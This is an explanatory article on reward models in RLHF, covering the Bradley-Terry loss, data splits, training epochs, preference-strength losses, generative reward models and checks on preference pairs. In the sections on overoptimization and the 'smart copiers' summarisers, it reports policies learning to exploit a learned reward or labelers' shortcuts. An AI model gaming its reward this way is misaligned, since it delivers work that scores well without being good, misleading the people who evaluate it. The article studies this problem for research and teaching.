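# Reward models in RLHF: training them, checking their data, and testing them on data they have not seen

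## What a reward model is and what it learns from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating how good the response is. Developers train it on preferences, meaning records of which of two responses a person (or another AI system) judged better. They then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number for it (the reward), and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the other models that relied on it.

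### Why comparisons and not a formula

Some tasks have a reward that a programmer can write down. A chess engine, for example, can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Helpfulness has no such formula. If an assistant were rewarded for long answers or polite words, training would produce long, polite answers whether or not they helped anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted. The designers can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, and learning a reward from human judgments relies on this ability to recognise a good result without being able to specify it.

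Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person judge every output would be far too expensive. Instead, people judge a small sample, and the reward model learns to predict their judgments and scores the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

The judgments are usually comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found it hard to get consistent fine-grained scores from people, while experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

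### From responses to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. Their model, InstructGPT, started as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. The team hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers. That gave them a model able to follow instructions, and the rest of the pipeline builds on it:

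1. The team sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from models that had learned from the written answers.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The team fitted a reward model to those pairs. It took the fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that predicts words, and trained the network to output a single score.
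4. The policy, meaning the language model under training, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy toward higher scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model held it back.

The team can repeat the last three steps. People rank new responses from the improved policy, and the team fits a new reward model to those rankings.

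### One preference pair

The unit of data in all this is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. Lambert uses a nervous speaker's plea for help to show how much two answers can differ in style alone. Freely adapted, with an annotator who likes the warmer answer, it gives this pair:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking. |
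| Chosen | That sounds stressful, and plenty of good speakers feel the same the night before. Run through the talk once, settle on the two points you want the room to take home, then stop and rest. |
| Rejected | You'll be fine. Go over the slides, get some sleep and quit overthinking it. |

The label records only which response the annotator preferred, not why they preferred it or how sure they were. An annotator who finds sympathy from software grating could have chosen the other response.

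Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.8 and the rejected one 0.6. The margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, here 1.2. Only the difference is meaningful, because adding ten to every score would leave every comparison unchanged. Training widens these margins by minimizing a loss function that decreases as chosen responses score higher relative to rejected ones.

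A margin above zero means that the model ranks the pair as the annotator did. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which this is true, and random guessing would get 50% on average. Accuracy does not depend on the size of a positive margin, so 0.01 counts as much as 5.

A finished reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, such as sixteen, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

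### Training, validation and test sets

A network with billions of parameters can fit a set of pairs in more than one way. It may learn something general, for instance that people under stress like advice they can act on tonight. It may also learn accidental patterns, such as the word "stressful" appearing more often in chosen responses, or memorise which responses were chosen. Overfitting is learning these accidental patterns or memorising the choices, so that accuracy rises on the training pairs but stalls or drops on new ones.

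A reward model can overfit preference data in a single pass, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one data set. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the network on it eight times. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, as one item. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after a single pass, or epoch, to avoid overfitting, and Lambert calls one epoch the most common practice for reward models.

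Developers can't detect overfitting from the training pairs alone, so they divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose how long to train, which settings to use, and which of several finished models to keep. They use the test set only once, at the end, to report the chosen model's score.

Validation and test pairs have to be separate because picking the model with the highest validation score favors models that got lucky on those pairs. If twenty reward models all had a true accuracy of 70% and each was scored on 500 validation pairs, chance would typically move each score by about two points in either direction. The best of the twenty would score about 74% if their errors were independent, but the same model would score about 70% on fresh test pairs.

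How the data is split also matters. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. Separately, they divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on labelers whose preferences were in the training data. The labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

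### Predictor and target

Pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses like those in its training data. RLHF also trains a policy to maximize the model's scores, which is a harder test because the policy moves toward whatever scores highest, and that may include responses unlike any the annotators compared. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the reward model as having to extrapolate further and further as the policy changes. At some point the score may keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

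A reward model can cause problems even when it predicts its labelers well. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train policies to summarise articles. The resulting models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening text. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the article's first three sentences. As one explanation, the team suggested that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. If so, the policy had learned to satisfy that shortcut. The team called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, since good marks from them would show only that the policy fits their habits.

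The policy needs a separate test, and the reward model that trained it is a poor choice for that test. Ouyang and colleagues had people compare outputs on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. Those people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. A reward model score could not have replaced that comparison, because the reward model had trained the policy and the team had also used its scores on validation prompts to pick the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The same question applies to any score in this field, namely whether the data behind it was already used to fit or choose the model being scored.

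### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Before RLHF was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per query. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. The team kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, and found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. To guard against overfitting, they held back 1/e of the data, about 37%, to validate each reward predictor.

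Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue a passage in a given style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons brought hardly any further gain. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

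### Where learned reward models are used now

RLHF is no longer the only method for this kind of training. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the policy receives a reward when its final answer matches the reference answer or its code passes the tests. Some developers also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, using a family of methods that began with direct preference optimization in 2023. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge answers. This avoids the cost of human labels, but Pan and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour their own outputs and that their judgments tend to depend on the order of the answers.

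A developer may use all of these to train a single model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a language model that grades research reports against a written rubric. For tasks with no checkable answer, the developers trained a reward model on preference pairs. Unlike the classic design, this reward model writes out its reasoning and compares each response with a fixed reference answer before giving a score. Bad pairs can still harm it, because it learns from them with a loss much like the one for ordinary reward models.

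Some evidence suggests that checkable rewards can't entirely replace reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward independently. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended. With a verifier, the gains levelled off regardless of the prompts. In mathematics and code, the choice hardly mattered, and training on chat prompts with a reward model performed nearly as well as training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The experiments used small models (three to eight billion parameters) that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

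Even rewards described as "verifiable" often rely on another model to check the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on two collections of problems, using a rule-based checker and two model-based ones. The kind of checker made little difference on a collection with many plain numerical answers, but a strong model-based checker was highly important on problems whose answers are harder to check.

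## Fitting a reward model to preference pairs

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. One training step on preference pairs goes like this:

1. Take a language model. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, at each token. Its output layer turns each vector into a probability for every possible next token.
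2. Replace the output layer with one that returns a single number. The new layer multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. It uses only the vector at the last token, because the network reads from left to right and no earlier vector reflects the whole response.
3. Run the prompt with the chosen response through the network, then the prompt with the rejected response. This gives two scores.
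4. Compute the loss from the difference between the scores.
5. Change the network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and go on to the next pairs.

Each training step uses a batch of pairs. The texts in a batch differ in length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The example code in Lambert's textbook therefore finds the last non-padding token and reads the score there. The loss takes one line of code, and most of the work is loading the data correctly.

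The choice of starting model can greatly affect how well a reward model performs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to accompany *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model must usually score one good response above three worse ones. With the same preference data, they got a score of 64.9 when they started from the base version of Llama 8B, an open model from Meta, and 72.8 when they started from the version Meta had trained to follow instructions.

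Ouyang and colleagues had found much less difference between starting models. They trained their final reward model from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public question-answering and reading data sets, mostly for historical reasons, and other versions of GPT-3 worked about as well. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and using it would have made reinforcement learning require far more compute.

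### Deriving the loss

The loss comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Each item has a strength, which is a positive number, and the probability that it beats another item is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In a reward model, the strength of a response with score r is eʳ. If the chosen response has score a, the rejected one has score b, and the margin is m = a − b, then

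P(chosen preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) = σ(m)

The middle step divides the top and bottom by eᵃ, so the probability depends only on the margin. Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the margin is zero. Equivalently, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the chosen response.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the problem into one of minimizing. For one pair this gives

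loss = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and training minimizes the average over all pairs. Papers use both forms, and they are equal. Lambert points out that maximizing the average log-probability is not the same as maximizing the average probability. The difference shows up on surprising labels. If the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 0.01, the loss on that pair is 4.6, whereas the average probability could never lose more than 1 on any pair.

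The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights, is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(m)) × (∇a − ∇b)

Each step therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score. The factor 1 − σ(m) scales the update and equals the probability the model gave to the annotator preferring the rejected response.

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin is 0.8. The model's probability for the annotator's choice is then 0.690, the loss is 0.371, and the gradient weight is 0.310. The table lists these values alongside those for other margins.

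| Margin | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| −4.0 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

The negative margins show the effect of a wrong label. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button on this pair, the margin would be −0.8 and the gradient weight would more than double. On a pair that the model already separates correctly by four points, swapping the label raises the gradient weight from 0.018 to 0.982, so one mislabelled pair has about as much weight as 55 correctly labelled pairs with the same four-point margin. Wrong labels therefore get the most weight on easy pairs, where there is the most reason to trust the model's ranking over the label. A pair of identical texts contributes no gradient, because both scores are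 always equal and their gradients cancel.

Bradley and Terry's model also assumes that one number per response can account for every comparison. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each comparison. The model multiplies them to get odds of 9 to 1, so it predicts that 90% prefer A to C. But a group of real raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because they judge each pair by a different quality, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

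### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the margin between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten to every score for one prompt and subtracting three from every score for another does not change the loss. The data therefore cannot determine the level of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 2 on a cooking question is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a legal question. This does not affect best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt, but a developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score is relying on a level that training did not determine. Ouyang and colleagues set the level before reinforcement learning by shifting all scores so that the answers their labelers had written averaged zero.

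The size of a margin does carry information, because it reflects how far raters agree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one response to another. The expected loss is then −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m)), and its slope is σ(m) − p. The slope is zero when the predicted probability equals the true share, so the best margin is

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best margin is zero if raters split evenly, 0.41 if 60% agree, 1.10 if 75% do, 2.20 if 90% do and 4.60 if 99% do. Random labelling mistakes shrink it in the same way. If everyone prefers the same response but one label in ten is wrong, the best margin is 2.20. Disagreement also limits how low the loss can go. Where raters split three to one, no margin can bring the average loss on fresh labels below 0.562, so a much lower loss on such data would suggest that something is wrong.

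Most training sets, however, contain only one label per pair. Taken alone, each pair then has an observed share of 100%, and the formula gives an infinite margin. A network large enough to tell every training pair apart can fit each label as if it were unanimous, even where other raters would have disagreed.

The loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) keeps falling as the margin m grows, but never reaches zero. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, its accuracy on them cannot improve, but doubling all the scores would still lower the loss. Training therefore keeps raising the model's confidence on these pairs, though more and more slowly because the gradient weight shrinks.

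That confidence can make validation loss much worse without changing how the model ranks responses. For example, a model that ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on those and −1 on the rest, has an average loss of 0.613. If further training stretches the margins to 3 and −3, the average loss rises to 0.949 while accuracy stays at 70%.

Stretching the scores has no effect on best-of-N sampling, which uses only their order. Reinforcement learning, however, trains the policy to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so tripling every score has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third.

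### Many pairs from one prompt

Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the choices, which assumes the choices are independent. InstructGPT's data violated this assumption because its pairs came from rankings. One person's ranking of K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28.

Ouyang and colleagues attributed the overfitting they saw with shuffled pairs to repetition, since each response was used in K − 1 separate updates. Their models tended to overfit after a single epoch, so they reasoned that repeating data within an epoch also caused overfitting.

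The overlap between pairs probably made things worse. A network that has learned to recognise one response as top-ranked can get the remaining pairs containing that response right without learning anything about why the labeler liked it, and widening the margins on those pairs then lowers the loss further.

The team's remedy, one batch element per prompt, changes the loss. For a prompt x it becomes

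loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

where r(x, y) is the score of response y, and the sum runs over every pair in which the labeler preferred y to z. Training then minimizes the average of this quantity over prompts.

With nine responses, the network processes each text once, computes all 36 differences from the same nine scores, and combines their gradients in one update. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives rankings of four and nine responses equal weight. Without this division, a ranking of four would count only a sixth as much as a ranking of nine. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, and the team dropped ties. The team reported much better validation accuracy and loss than with shuffled pairs, using less computation.

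Another option is to model the whole ranking. In the Plackett-Luce model, which Lambert describes, the labeler picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is its eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over the responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The developers of Starling, an early open model trained with RLHF, used a loss of this kind.

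### One epoch or more

InstructGPT's reward model, like most, was trained for one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by up to 50% gave similar results. But when they trained for several epochs, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly got worse.

Malik, Lambert and colleagues tested this practice by training reward models for one, two and three epochs. The table gives the models' average scores on RewardBench 2. Tulu 3 and Qwen 2.5 are open language models. The Tulu collection contains about 270,000 preference pairs, and the Skywork collection contains about 80,000.

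| Starting model and pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch on the Tulu pairs raised the Tulu-based model's score by about three points. At the highest rate, every additional epoch lowered the score. Three epochs never beat two, so the team compared only one and two epochs in its remaining experiments. It listed the best run for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those runs lasted two epochs.

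That count is limited evidence. The team picked each run by its score on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark used to judge which runs were best, so luck helped decide which ones made the list. Two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. Gains of 0.3 or 1.1 points in the table may therefore be noise, though gains of three points are probably real.

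Training the reward models for longer did no visible harm to the policies trained with them. The team used some of these reward models to train a policy that had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had seen similar prompts, the policy's average rose to between 59.5 and 60.7 with one epoch of reward model training, and to between 59.6 and 60.2 with two or three. The policy reached 60.2 even with the reward model that had dropped to 49.8 on the benchmark after three epochs at the highest learning rate. That reward model was worse at picking the best of sixteen responses, averaging 48.0, against 51.5 for a one-epoch model at the same learning rate.

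OpenAI and Malik's team measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's warning was about validation loss, which overconfidence can raise without changing how the model ranks responses. RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether the reward model scores the good response highest. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar difference between measures in the language model they fine-tuned on written answers. Its validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but more epochs improved both its reward model scores and its human ratings, and they trained it for sixteen.

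An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing training across data sets. In InstructGPT's rankings, a response could appear in eight pairs per epoch. If each response appears in only one pair, the network is trained on it only twice in two epochs. The number of epochs is best chosen together with the learning rate, by measuring both loss and accuracy on validation pairs.

### Using the strength of a preference

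The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response the annotator preferred. Annotators can also record how strong the preference was, or rate each response separately. These approaches are hard to compare when every data set contains different prompts and responses, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected several kinds of judgment on the same prompts and responses. Their annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then said which response they preferred, whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and why.

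Call the strength k, with k = 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. There are two simple ways to use it:

margin loss = −ln σ(m − k)

scaled loss = −k ln σ(m)

Two losses use k, a rating of how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, is close to zero only when the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected response's by well over k. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues proposed, multiplies the pair's loss by k, which has the same effect as repeating the pair k times.

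If the annotator in the worked example, where the margin is 0.8, had called the chosen response much better, the gradient weight would rise from 0.310 to 0.900 under the margin loss and to 0.930 under the scaled loss. The two weights differ more later in training. When the margin has reached 4, the weight is still 0.269 under the margin loss but only 0.054 under the scaled loss.

The margin loss also treats the annotators' ratings as log odds. A 3 on their scale becomes three units of log odds, or odds of about 20 to 1, but a rating of "much better" doesn't necessarily correspond to those odds.

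All the models in the next table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The scores are from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

| Method | What annotators must supply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | Direction of preference | 91.5 |
| Margin loss | Direction and strength | 91.5 |
| Scaled loss | Direction and strength | 92.7 |
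| Regression on helpfulness | One rating per response | 93.0 |
| Regression on five attributes | Five ratings per response | 92.4 |
| Scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness regression | Ratings, direction and strength | 93.7 |

At this level of accuracy, the limited number of test pairs alone would typically shift a score by about half a point. The scaled loss's 1.2-point lead over the ordinary loss is therefore suggestive, while the 0.3-point gap between the scaled loss and the helpfulness regression is weak evidence of a difference. The margin loss gave no overall improvement when training started from the plain Llama model. This is consistent with Lambert's report that Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as training scaled up.

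Unlike the other methods, regression needs no pairs. The network predicts the rating of a single response, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the actual one. Because every response has a fixed target, the level of the scores is no longer arbitrary, and minimizing the loss does not require margins to grow without limit. But the method depends on people giving consistent absolute ratings, which Ziegler and colleagues had found hard to obtain.

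Ratings are also coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues' annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. A developer can derive pairs from ratings by marking the higher-rated response as chosen, but in the team's early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs were noticeably weaker than those trained on direct preferences.

The best result came from training a reward model to predict helpfulness before training it on preference pairs. Such a model gives sensible scores from the start of preference training, which avoids the high initial loss of a fresh model. This improved the evaluation score for all three pairwise losses, to 92.7 with the ordinary loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

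For problems with a definite answer, annotators or programs can label solutions instead of comparing them. An outcome reward model, as Lambert defines it, learns from solutions marked right or wrong and predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model needs a label for every reasoning step. These labels take more work to collect but show where a solution goes wrong. Training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, as some papers do, produces an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, even when it is called an outcome reward model.

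### Reward models that write a critique first

A generative reward model keeps its language model's output layer. It writes a critique of one or more responses, then gives a score or verdict. Developers can prompt an existing language model to judge or train one on preference data.

Early evidence favoured conventional reward models over generative ones. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write justifications like their annotators' and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version that named the better response without a justification scored 90.0, so the human explanations made the model less accurate. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. Lambert likewise writes that generative reward models tend to score lower on reward model benchmarks. When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2, a conventional reward model with only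 8 billion parameters led their table at 84.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5.

Later results with a different training method suggest the opposite. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 annotated pairs and used them to train both conventional and generative reward models. The conventional models used the scaled loss, while the generative ones learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning, without imitating human explanations. The team tested both kinds on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers differ from the right ones by as little as a word, and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

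| Training pairs | RM-Bench, conventional | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, conventional | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 pairs | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English pairs only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual pairs only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference pairs | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The team's main comparison is between the best conventional and best generative scores on each benchmark, which are 82.4 and 84.2 on RM-Bench and 73.7 and 75.1 on JudgeBench. Those scores come from different models, chosen by their results on the same benchmarks. It is fairer to compare models trained on the same pairs. The generative model scores higher in seven of those eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.2 points, and 0.3 points lower in the other.

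Even so, the critique may not explain all of the improvement, because the two kinds of model had different starting points. The conventional ones started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team first tried that model for the generative approach too, without success, then switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already trained to reason before answering. The results also varied by subject. With multilingual training pairs, the generative model scored 91.9 on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, against 82.4 for the conventional one, but 77.2 on chat, against 86.2. Starting from a model that was better at reasoning might produce this pattern.

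Generative models can also become more accurate with more computation. When Wang and colleagues drew 32 critiques per response and averaged the scores, the best results rose to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench. But a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a conventional score, and 32 take more than 3,200 times as much. Wang and colleagues therefore consider generative models much less practical for RLHF, which has to score huge numbers of responses, and more useful for small evaluations. Some developers accept the extra computation anyway, including the Step 3.5 Flash team.

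## Checking that each preference pair is well formed

The Bradley-Terry loss needs only two scores, so it returns a number even if one response is blank or the two responses answer different questions. Training on such broken records therefore usually finishes without an error message. A reward-example validator is code that inspects every preference pair before training and accepts, repairs or rejects it.

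A validator can only check that each record contains a comparison to learn from. It can't detect whether the annotator chose well, because a well-formed record can still have the wrong response marked as chosen.

### Eight checks and what happens without them

The order matters, because later checks rely on earlier ones. Code can't compare two responses, for instance, until it knows where the prompt ends.

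1. The record has every required field, and each field has the right type. Without this check, a missing response can turn into the word "None" when code converts it to text. The network then learns to score real answers above "None", which is useless, or below it if the missing response was the chosen one.
2. Both sides have the same prompt. If they don't, the score levels of the two prompts no longer cancel out of the margin, and the network can lower the loss by scoring one question above another, whatever the answers are.
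3. Both responses contain text. A blank rejected response is easy to beat, so the pair soon has a wide margin and contributes almost nothing. A blank chosen response does more damage. If the network already scores answers above blanks, the gradient weight is close to 1, and the pair pushes the score of a real answer down.
4. Each side ends with an assistant turn. The score comes from the last token, so if the user has the last word, the network may learn to score the user's reaction. "Thanks, that worked" is a good clue to which response won, but it won't be there when the reward model has to score a fresh answer.
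5. The role markers and the chat template are right. A chat template is code that joins the messages into one text and inserts markers to show who is speaking. If the markers differ between the two sides, the network can tell chosen from rejected by the markers alone, which is a label leak.
6. The chosen response differs from the rejected one. An identical pair adds to the loss, teaches nothing and distorts accuracy.
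7. Any ratings in the record agree with the label. If the chosen response has a rating of 2 and the rejected one a 5, either the ratings or the label must be wrong. The ordinary loss ignores ratings and trains on the label, right or wrong. The scaled loss, −k ln σ(m), can fail badly if a developer computes k by subtracting the ratings. Here k would be −3, and the loss 3 ln σ(m) has no lower limit, so training can go on reducing it by pushing the margin further below zero.
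8. Both texts fit the length limit after tokenization, and the earlier checks still hold for the tokens the network will receive. Otherwise the network may train on a different pair from the one that passed.

Template faults are easy to overlook because using the wrong template for both responses in a pair barely changes accuracy. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports one reward model's results on 985 test pairs with the right template and with a wrong one. The wrong template lowered the average scores of chosen and rejected responses by about one point each, so most of the shift cancelled and accuracy changed by only one or two percentage points. If only one response in each pair had the wrong template, the shift would not cancel, and margins would move by about one point on average, compared with an average margin of less than 0.2 in absolute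 value in this test.

Templates can also change the text in ways a developer doesn't expect. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards, shows that the template for Qwen2, an open model, adds a system message when the conversation has none. Hugging Face also describes a template that drops the tags around the model's reasoning from an assistant message once another message follows it, so the same message can produce different tokens in the middle of a conversation than at the end. A validator should apply the template first and then compare the resulting texts.

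### What an identical pair does to loss and accuracy

If the two responses in a pair are identical, they get the same score, so the pair adds ln(1 + e⁰) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the loss. It adds nothing to the gradient, because the gradients of the two scores cancel. With the margin loss, the gradient is also zero, but the loss is larger, about ln(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05 for a pair that annotators marked "much better" (k = 3).

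Pairs whose two responses are identical are unlikely to be noticeable in the loss curve. Suppose that a share q of the pairs are like this and the others have an average loss of L. The overall average loss is then (1 − q)L + q ln 2, and the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − q. If 4% of the pairs have identical responses and the rest have an average loss of 0.500, the overall average is 0.508.

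Accuracy changes more, by an amount that depends on how the software counts ties. For example, if 40 of 1,000 test pairs contain two identical responses and a reward model ranks 720 of the other 960 pairs correctly, its accuracy on those 960 is 75%.

| How the software counts a tie | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| As wrong | 72.0% |
| As half right | 74.0% |
| As right | 76.0% |

So two teams could report results four points apart for the same model on the same pairs. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to TRL's reward trainer, counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie counts as wrong.

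Identical texts don't always get identical scores. In a test reported in Interconnects, a DeBERTa-type model scored five copies of one text in a single batch, and the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. The library didn't handle batches properly for that kind of model and gave no warning. A fault like this makes an identical pair count as right or wrong more or less at random. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would also give the two copies different scores, so the pair would produce a noisy gradient instead of a zero one. TRL disables dropout by default.

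TRL also has an optional loss term that pulls all scores toward zero. With that term switched on, even a pair of identical responses contributes a small gradient, but that gradient contains no information about which responses people prefer.

### Truncation can create identical pairs

Every model has a limit on the number of tokens it can process, and developers often set a lower one to save memory. Software may cut longer texts to fit. If two responses differ only in the part that is cut, they are identical when they reach the network, even if a validator has compared the full texts and found a difference.

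Suppose the limit is 512 tokens, the prompt takes up 480, and the two responses have 60 and 75 tokens but start with the same 32, perhaps because they restate the question. If the software cuts the end of each text, only the prompt and those 32 tokens remain in both. The pair passed check 6 before truncation, but its two texts are now identical, so it has a loss of ln 2 and no gradient. If the prompt alone fills the limit, this happens to every pair with that prompt, however different the responses are.

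Cutting from the start keeps both responses whole but removes 28 prompt tokens from one side and 43 from the other, so the prompts no longer match. A developer who has to shorten the prompt should remove the same 43 tokens from both sides.

Truncation can also remove the reason for a pair's label, even when the two responses still differ. If the rejected response's only mistake is in its last paragraph and truncation removes that paragraph, training fits the reward model to the annotator's choice using only the remaining text, which doesn't contain the mistake.

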